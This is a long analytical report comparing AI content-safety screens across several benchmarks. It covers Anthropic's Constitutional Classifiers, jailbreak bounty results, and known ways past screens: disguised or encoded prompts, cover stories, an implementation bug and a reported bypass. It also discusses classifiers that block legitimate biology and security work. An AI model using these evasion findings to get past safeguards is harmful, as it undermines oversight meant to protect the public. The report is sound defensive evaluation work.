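PIGuard's false-positive rate was 0.3% on the injection sets and 58.5% on the jailbreak sets, which also shows how much the rate depends on the harmless examples in the test. A vendor could truthfully quote only the lower rate, but a customer whose users write unusual prompts could see far more false alarms.

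### Speed and cost

Waibl and colleagues also measured how long each system takes to check a single prompt, and what it costs:

| System | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.19 seconds | $0.13, or $0.004 in large batches |
| Lakera Guard | 0.21 seconds | Free tier |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.34 seconds | Free |
| Ministral 3B | 0.43 seconds | $0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 seconds | $0.06 |
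| GPT-5.2 | 1.04 seconds | $0.49 |

Checking both the prompt and the response would add about a third of a second with Qwen3Guard and more than two seconds with GPT-5.2. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen3Guard, because it ran on hardware the researchers rented, while the times for the online services include network delay. Among the online services, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast on ordinary content. There is no timed run for Azure.

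The cost per prompt of an open-weight classifier depends mostly on how heavily it is used. Qwen3Guard is more expensive than gpt-oss-120b if it handles one prompt at a time, but far cheaper if it handles hundreds at once. The graphics processor in the single-prompt test rents for $2.39 an hour, or about $1,700 for a month of continuous use. A small company would pay that even if its assistant received only ten questions a day, so it would probably do better with a service that charges per request.

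An earlier summary by Waibl and colleagues, for the machine learning conference ICML, covered 28 systems and reported that the leading specialised classifiers were about ten times cheaper than general models on ordinary content. The current version drops that claim and attributes the cost to how a company runs the system. It keeps the finding that specialised systems are about five times as fast.

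CeSIA also runs a public leaderboard. According to CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the default ranking gives equal weight to detection, false positives, speed and cost, so a system can offset a good deal of missed harm by being fast and cheap. Users can change the weights, and anyone choosing a screen for a high-risk product should do so.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Three of the 11 categories come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. BELLS-O covers all but loss of control, which its designers consider outside the job of a content screen.

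The relevant part of the code applies to very few companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text and includes a statement from the chairs of the drafting group, who had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations. They had in mind the developers of the most advanced models, so the obligations would not cover a bank that builds a chat assistant on someone else's model. Those developers are supposed to consider the software around a model as well as the model itself, so a screen's detection rate could become relevant.

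On the three shared categories, Qwen3Guard detected an average of 97% of prompts, OpenAI's service 72% and Azure 28%. A developer couldn't rely on Azure's text analysis alone to guard against these risks, and Microsoft doesn't offer it for that purpose.

Even a high score would be limited evidence of compliance with the code. The code covers very large-scale harm, while many of the test prompts describe ordinary crimes and cruelty. One cyber prompt is about spying on someone through a home camera, and one manipulation prompt is about making someone feel unappreciated. A classifier could catch all of these and still miss a technical question from someone planning an attack on a power grid.

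### What the benchmark leaves out

BELLS-O tests screening systems only on single messages. It includes no conversations in which a harmful request builds up over several turns, and no agents that fetch web pages or use tools. Amazon's session-aware checks and Azure's tool checkpoints address those cases, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they work. The ordinary harmful prompts are also short and almost all in English.

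The researchers used no live traffic and didn't connect the screening systems to a model that would answer the prompts. A missed prompt therefore counts as a failure even if most commercial models would have refused it, and the detection rates can't be converted into a rate of actual harm. The test also leaves out attackers who adjust their prompts after each refusal.

The results may soon be out of date. The newest general model in the test, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. GPT-5.2's detection rate on prompts also fell by 4.3 points in about six months, even though the model version was fixed, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

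The largest gap for cloud customers is that BELLS-O has no results for Google's Model Armor, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Azure's Prompt Shields, or the filters in Foundry as a customer would set them up. CeSIA's test software already includes connections to Bedrock Guardrails and Prompt Shields, so an outside researcher could fill part of this gap. A company could also use the software to test its own thresholds, but it would need a commercial licence for the software and CeSIA's permission to use the datasets.

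## Tests on other languages, unfamiliar prompts and reasoning traces

The prompts in BELLS-O's test of harmful content are short, plainly worded and almost all in English. But a bank's customers may write in Thai or give a plausible excuse for a harmful request, and the bank's AI assistant may write pages of reasoning before it answers. Other researchers have tested screens under these conditions, and most of their results are worse than BELLS-O's.

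### Seven Southeast Asian languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested Model Armor, Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation service and about 20 other screens. The benchmark has 21,640 prompts and responses in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. For the general part, the researchers took 600 prompts and their responses from public English test sets and translated them with Google's software, and native speakers edited every translation. The questions are therefore nearly the same in all eight languages, although the editors could make the wording ruder if that sounded more natural.

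The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows how precision (the share of flags that are correct) changes with recall (the share of harmful prompts caught, also called the detection rate) as researchers lower the threshold for flagging a prompt. The area is larger when a screen catches most of the harmful prompts before raising many false alarms. A screen that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one scores 100, while random ranking scores about the percentage of harmful prompts in the test, which was 58 for the general prompts.

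The table gives these scores and the results at one fixed threshold per screen. The detection rates follow from the false-positive rates and F1 scores that Tasawong and colleagues published. (F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number.)

| Screen | Score: English | Score: regional languages | Detection: English | Detection: regional languages | False positives: English / regional |
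|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 50% | 37% | 16% / 17% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 42% | 22% | 7% / 6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 54% | 27% | 5% / 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 79% | 69% | 12% / 12% |

All four did worse in the regional languages, and some results were much worse than the averages. Model Armor caught 48% of the harmful prompts in Thai but 25% in Burmese. OpenAI's service caught none of the 349 harmful prompts in Burmese. Llama Guard, an open-weight model, detected more harmful prompts in the regional languages than the three commercial services did in English.

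The area scores understate how much the commercial services lost. Azure's score fell by 5.5 points, for example, while its detection rate almost halved.

Area scores are also a poor way to compare services that return only a few levels. Model Armor returns four and Azure eight, while OpenAI's service returns a continuous score. If hundreds of prompts share a level, the area score doesn't reflect any finer distinction the classifier may have made. But ties can also raise a score. In one part of the test, Model Armor flagged none of the English responses about customs in Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, yet scored between 63 and 68. A service that rated every response the same would get exactly these scores, because the calculation draws a straight line across the missing levels. A service that gave every general prompt the same rating would score 79.1, the same as Model Armor's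 score in English.

### Prompts about local taboos

Tasawong and colleagues also tested whether screens can recognize what counts as harmful in a particular country. Native speakers wrote one set of prompts about local festivals, landmarks and public figures, each with a clearly safe or clearly harmful purpose. Most screens classified these well. Model Armor scored 86.6 in English and 75.6 in the regional languages.

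The scores were much lower on a set of requests about local taboos, such as breaking the customs for giving alms to monks in Myanmar. The researchers collected about 120 taboos in each country and turned them into requests for articles, advertisements and instructions. Model Armor scored 40.1 in English and 33.8 in the regional languages, and Azure scored 37.6 and 30.2.

Part of that fall is arithmetic. Only about 22% of the taboo prompts count as harmful, compared with 58% of the general ones, so random ranking would score about 22 instead of 58. The detection rates confirm that the screens did get worse, though by amounts that the area scores don't convey:

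| Screen | Taboo prompts caught: English | Taboo prompts caught: regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | 25% | 29% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 15% | 4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9% | 2% |

Model Armor caught slightly more in the regional languages, but its false-positive rate also rose, from about 11% to 18%.

It's debatable how many of these misses are the screens' fault. Four annotators labelled each prompt, and more than half of the prompts ended up as "sensitive", often because the annotators disagreed. The researchers treated those prompts as safe, so flagging them counted as a false alarm. Even some of the clearer labels may surprise an outsider, such as the annotators' acceptance of a newsletter saying that people may touch Buddhist monks without asking. Neither Google nor Microsoft has a category for breaches of local custom, so the low scores partly reflect the limits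 of what the screens cover, as Azure's did in BELLS-O.

The general prompts are better evidence of weakness in the languages themselves. None of the seven regional languages was on Google's June 2025 list of tested languages, and none is among the eight in which Microsoft trained and tested its harm classifiers. The study's description of its method doesn't mention Model Armor's multi-language detection setting. Google has since updated its filters, so Model Armor may now perform differently. The study didn't include Amazon's Standard tier, which supports far more languages.

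One alternative for screening Thai or Burmese is the model in *SEA-Guard* (2026), which its developers trained on culturally specific examples in the same eight languages as the benchmark. A company should test any screen separately in each language it serves, because an average over seven languages would have hidden OpenAI's complete failure in Burmese.

### Prompts the screen may have seen before

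Developers can train their screens on public test sets, including the sources of SEA-SafeguardBench's general prompts. If a screen has learned the test prompts, a problem called benchmark contamination, its score will overstate how well it handles new ones.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open screening models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which later ranked first on prompts in BELLS-O, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

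These accuracy figures also count harmless prompts that the model correctly let through. Judging by Young's other results, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell about as steeply, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

How Young made the new prompts matters more than their number. Most of them hide a harmful purpose behind a legitimate one, such as academic research or a company's security test. Young labels 135 of the 145 as prompts that models should refuse. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but some of the examples look harmless. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A shop might reasonably want its staff to refuse, but the message is hardly a threat that a screen should catch.

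### Whether contamination explains the fall

Unlike the public prompts, the new ones can't have appeared in the models' training data, and they are also much less blatant. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination and that a change in prompt style could also explain the gap.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and many generated by other models. The description mentions no step to remove prompts that also appear in public tests. Some test prompts may therefore have been in the training data, though the omission isn't evidence that they were.

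BELLS-O helps separate the two explanations because about 300 of its clearly harmful prompts were handwritten for the test. Qwen3Guard missed about 56 of the test's 1,100 harmful prompts. Even if all 56 were handwritten, it would still have caught 81% of the handwritten ones. New wording alone therefore doesn't cut Qwen3Guard's catch rate to one harmful prompt in three. The disguises, and perhaps some questionable labels, probably account for most of the fall Young found.

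Contamination may still explain a smaller part, since every system in BELLS-O did better on public prompts than on handwritten ones.

The two studies may also have scored Qwen3Guard differently. Waibl and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as harmful, but Young doesn't say how that study treated it. The choice could matter a great deal for disguised requests, because their intent is hard to judge. In the Qwen team's tests, counting "controversial" as harmful raised the F1 score on one public test set from 76.0 to 91.4 and lowered it on another from 82.8 to 68.9.

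Qwen3Guard's lead in BELLS-O is compatible with its collapse in Young's study. It seems to be very good at recognising openly harmful requests but poor at recognising harmful requests presented as legitimate. BELLS-O left out borderline prompts and didn't test Qwen3Guard on its jailbreak sets, so the model's first place there doesn't cover the kind of prompt it handled worst in Young's study.

### Why a small gap can mislead

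Young recommends judging screens mainly by how well they generalise, meaning how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. By that standard, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, an open-weight model from IBM, did best:

| Model | Accuracy: public prompts | Accuracy: new prompts | Harmless prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12% |
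| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34% |

But the two models with the smallest gaps also misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts. Since 135 of the 145 new prompts count as harmful, a screen that flagged every message would be 93% accurate. Models that flag too much therefore score well on the new set. A bank that chose Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small gap would probably block many ordinary questions. Young's new set needed far more harmless prompts with the same kinds of cover story, such as real questions from security staff and researchers, to show whether any model can distinguish them from harmful ones.

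Young also found that two models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful content the model was supposed to detect. Users wouldn't normally see this text, because the application only checks the screen's output for a verdict. The more practical danger is that the application finds no verdict and lets the prompt through. Developers can prevent this by treating any output without a readable verdict as a failed check.

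The study doesn't cover commercial services, because their terms restrict tests with adversarial prompts. So customers of Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't use it to estimate how their own screens would handle a disguised request. They could write a few hundred disguised requests for their own business, along with similar-sounding harmless ones, and keep them private so that no developer can train on them.

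### Screening a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning, called a reasoning trace, can contain harmful instructions even when the model then refuses the request. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 screening models could detect such cases.

The researchers had four small reasoning models answer 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Two were ordinary models that refuse many harmful requests, and the other two were copies edited to suppress refusals. After incomplete results were removed, 5,000 sets remained, each with a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final response. About 46% of the traces and 45% of the responses were harmful. These shares are much higher than a bank would see, partly because of the edited models.

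Wu and colleagues report exact miss and false-positive rates only for the model with the best balance at each stage. The table also gives the average F1 score of all 18 models and the score a screen would get by flagging everything.

| What the screen checked | Best-balanced model | Misses | False positives | Average F1, 18 models | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% | 75.8 | About 73 |
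| Reasoning traces | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% | 66.3 | About 63 |
| Final responses | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% | 70.5 | About 62 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are harder to judge than prompts or responses. The comparison with responses supports this, because the share of harmful items is almost the same in traces and responses. The comparison with prompts is weaker evidence, because a larger share of the prompts was harmful. That raises F1 even for a screen with no skill, and could alone produce about the gap they found between the average F1 scores for prompts and traces.

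Some individual models do perform poorly on reasoning traces. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 86.4 on prompts to 59.6 on traces, lower than it would have scored by flagging everything. Its main problem was missing harmful content, whereas Google's open-weight ShieldGemma models flagged large amounts of harmless text.

Training on reasoning doesn't guarantee a good result either. The Qwen team included reasoning in Qwen3Guard's training data, and the 4B version had an F1 score of 84.0 on the team's own test of reasoning and responses, but 72.0 on the traces in TRACE. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the tests have different mixes of content, but a developer's figure may not hold on another model's reasoning.

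Three AI models voted on whether each text in TRACE was harmful, and people intervened only when none of the models in the majority could quote a matching passage as evidence. A screen can therefore be marked wrong for correctly classifying a text that the models mislabeled. This is more likely with long traces, where a model may mention a dangerous idea only to reject it.

Prompts disguised by encoding caused the sharpest drop. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on the accompanying reasoning traces fell from 84.3 to 38.9, and two of the three Qwen3Guard models detected none of the harmful ones. Model Armor doesn't decode such text, so it may have the same weakness, though Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

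### What this means for services that skip reasoning

Amazon's guardrails don't check a model's reasoning when they are attached to a model call. A gap like this matters little if the bank's assistant discards its reasoning after answering. But if the app displays the reasoning, logs it or passes it to another agent, checking the final response won't protect against unsafe content in the reasoning.

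Checking the prompt would prevent some of these cases, since the model produces no reasoning when a request is blocked. The check would be least useful against disguised requests, where the model may work out the real purpose while it reasons.

The bank could send the reasoning through a separate check, but the error rates in TRACE suggest that this would be expensive. If 1,000 of a million traces were harmful and the screen performed as well as YuFeng-XGuard-8B did, it would catch about 860 of the harmful traces and raise almost 158,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 180 would be correct. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because some harmless traces in TRACE discuss harmful requests and are easier to mistake for harmful ones than reasoning about a card payment.

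Staff reviewing the flags would also get little help finding the problem. Wu and colleagues compared explanations from three of the screening model families with the passages that justified each label, and the best overlap score on reasoning traces was about 15 out of 100. A reviewer might have to read several pages to find the sentence that caused the flag, or to confirm that there wasn't one. For most chat assistants, keeping the reasoning hidden and deleting it would be cheaper and safer than screening it.

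## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its own screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a narrow and severe kind of harm. The cloud companies sell screens with broad categories that customers can adjust, whereas Anthropic trains its classifiers and sets their thresholds itself. It first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it produces their training data from a set of written rules, or constitution.

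### What the classifiers are meant to stop

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produce detailed, specific harmful information. A method that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs help with most of them and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

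If a process has ten steps and a person has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each, the chance of ten full answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they present only as an illustration. The calculation assumes the steps are independent and doesn't account for someone with a chemistry degree, who could fill in several of the gaps.

### From written rules to training data

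The constitution lists allowed and forbidden content in plain language. In the chemical weapons example, allowed content includes lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. Forbidden content includes help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them, or producing them on a larger scale. The allowed list keeps the classifier from flagging everything that mentions a chemical.

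Anthropic turns these rules into a classifier in five steps:

1. A model without safety training writes questions that fall under each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and otherwise rewrites the examples, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms.
4. An automated system adds new jailbreak attempts.
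5. Anthropic mixes in harmless text, which it collects from contractors rather than from customers' conversations, and trains the classifier on the whole set.

When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for enough real requests for weapons to turn up. But generated text tends to be tidier than what people type, so a classifier can look more accurate in tests than it is in use.

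*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, makes that point about generated text and applies Anthropic's method to an open-weight classifier for general harms. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful one has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. On seven public test sets, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Other developers can evidently use the method, but these results are not evidence about Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic hasn't released those, so outsiders can't run them on their own hardware as they can with Qwen3Guard.

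### The 2025 design

The first version had two classifiers. One read the prompt. The other read the response as the model produced it, without access to the prompt, and estimated after each token how likely the whole response was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the response off.

The model alone blocked 14% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, and the model with classifiers blocked over 95%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

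Sharma and colleagues gave human testers an earlier version. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions, and none found a method that worked on all ten. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product. The 0.38% figure comes from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. The same improved method applied to the original CBRN rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

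### Reading the response together with its prompt

A response can look harmless on its own but be harmful as an answer to a particular prompt. Further testing showed that the 2025 design was weak in such cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that takes both the prompt and the response as input.

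The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone and can block it immediately. As the model writes, the classifier checks the growing response alongside the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, and can stop the response at any point. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. But it was larger than the model that had been reading the responses, so the new design cost 50% more to run.

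### A cheap first stage

To lower the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate second classifier. The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

| Stage | Share of traffic checked | Cost per check | Average cost per exchange |
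|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Second | 10% | 1 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 0.433 |

The first stage uses 0.333 of the total 0.433 units of compute, or 77%, which matches the figure in the paper. Running the second classifier on everything would use 1 unit, about 2.3 times as much as the two-stage system.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. They attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives 6.9, not 5.4, so the published figures are probably rounded, or the calculation leaves out some of the system's compute.

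The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first flags, and the system blocks only those that both flag. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing, but any harmful exchange it misses gets through. If the first stage caught 98% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold so that that stage flagged the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collection.

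### A probe on the model's activations

In the final version, the first stage is no longer a separate model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes, and normally discards them after use. A linear probe is a small formula that turns these numbers into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t* from all the model's layers, and *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation. To compute *W*ᵀψₜ, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. The function σ converts the total, *z*, into a probability between 0 and 1 by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A total of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives about 95%, and −3 gives about 5%. Training finds the weights and constant that best separate harmful exchanges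 from harmless ones.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to this basic method. First, they averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word wouldn't cause a flag, and they use a running average when the probe is in service. Second, they gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless words, so a probe trained to flag every token in one would learn to flag ordinary openings.

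The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers, the probe missed fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their totals:

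*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

It does this only for the exchanges that the probe escalates, about 5.5% of traffic. The final system uses about an eighth as much computing as the two-stage system without a probe. Anthropic's own summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts this at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model.

A probe requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic has this access for Claude, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves, but a screening service that sees only the text going in and out does not. Each new model also needs its own probe.

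### What the testers found

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a method that worked on eight CBRN questions. Other AI models graded the answers against a checklist of expected details. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

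| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Methods that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the counts are very small. If the final system were no better than the 2025 design, chance would produce a result this good about one time in seven. The evidence is firmer for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A difference that large from the 2025 design would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, although one tester may send thousands of similar ones.

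The test conditions also changed between rounds. The systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before the last two rounds. It also began giving testers sample questions with their grading checklists, which probably made the later rounds harder for the classifiers.

These rates measure how hard it is to discover a method, not how often an attack succeeds. Someone who has found a working method can reuse and share it until Anthropic notices and retrains the classifiers. The four complete methods against the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours to find, by their finders' own account, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

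Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74% to 49% with one known method and to 32% with another. Many of the answers an amateur got this way would be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

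### Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak

Cunningham and colleagues use two standards for a universal jailbreak. A footnote defines it as a method that works on a majority of the target questions, but their main result counts only methods that work on all eight. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. It worked on at least six questions, so it counts as a universal jailbreak under the footnote's definition but not under the stricter standard.

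Against the two-stage system without a probe, testers in the bounty programme also found no method that worked on all eight questions. But according to another footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The company's statement that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" therefore applies only to the final system. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for testing "various versions", but don't say which versions or what these groups found.

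Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* confirms that government testers found universal jailbreaks in the company's defences, and that the company used these findings to improve them. Skilled testers with time and good tools have therefore succeeded where a large bounty programme failed. A state-backed weapons programme would presumably resemble these testers more than the average bounty hunter.

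Anthropic also chose the questions, designed the grading and decided what counted as success. The choice of questions matters a good deal, since only four reports in the 2025 test succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. The grading is also uncertain because it was difficult to separate general knowledge from information that would help someone build a weapon. That could make the classifiers look either weaker or stronger than they are.

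### What a 0.05% flag rate means

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a new system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

For ten million exchanges, that would mean:

- The probe escalates about 550,000 exchanges to the second stage.
- The system flags 5,000.
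- The other 9,995,000 pass.

Even if all 5,000 flags were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, far lower than most of the rates in the independent tests of general screens. Most of the flags could still be wrong. If ten of the ten million exchanges were real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system caught all ten, the other 4,990 flags would be false. In its summary, Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper's figure includes every flagged query, harmless or not.

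A low flag rate doesn't show how many harmful exchanges got through, because a screen that was switched off would flag nothing. Finding the misses would require searching the traffic that passed. Some of the danger is real. WDBO (2026) reported that Anthropic had found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

In its summary, Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That figure compares the new CBRN system on live traffic with the chemical-weapons classifiers in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design for CBRN, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less, 0.036%, so the final system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

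### The extension to hacking

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is much better at hacking than the company's earlier public models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes new cybersecurity classifiers modelled on the CBRN ones, with a probe followed by a second classifier. When they flag a request, most of Anthropic's products send it to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing, which the company calls a fallback.

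In a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often been working for some time before it was blocked. Nobody tried to disguise the purpose of the attempts, so the test measures detection of open misuse, not resistance to jailbreaks.

Several groups tested that resistance:

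| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Short hacking tasks | Completed 5% on Fable 5, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
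| UK AISI, on the launch version | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The AISI result is the most informative because government specialists tested the final launch version and chose their own methods. They got answers to single questions within hours but could not reliably complete long tasks by release. AISI described its findings as interim and warned against using the time it took to measure the safeguards' strength. The bounty participants worked under tighter limits because they couldn't automate their attempts through a programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers might do.

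Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It argued that the bypass was minor because much weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

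Developers and outsiders don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied the jailbreak was real. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a method helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A method that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0, however many tasks it works on.

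Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the severity scale, so the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks that the company would rate as high or medium.

### Legitimate work that the classifiers block

The 0.05% figure comes from an older model and doesn't describe Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. For example, a student's question about cell division could go to a weaker model because it was about biology.

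In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Written rules let staff narrow the screen within weeks. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

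Anthropic has a serious argument for blocking so much. Scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and a request for help with that may look the same whoever sends it. If only the sender differs, no classifier can tell from the text whether the request is legitimate. Anthropic addresses this by checking identities, and it has a programme that gives vetted life scientists models with looser safeguards. False alarms mostly affect researchers outside such programmes, and a rate averaged over all traffic does not show how often the screen interrupts them.

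Security staff have a similar problem because Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their own systems. Anthropic blocks it because the model can't verify that the client has agreed. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September, Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms on cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5.

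### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

A programming error can make a safeguard fail even when its classifier works. In the 2025 test, one report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the tester had benefited from a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

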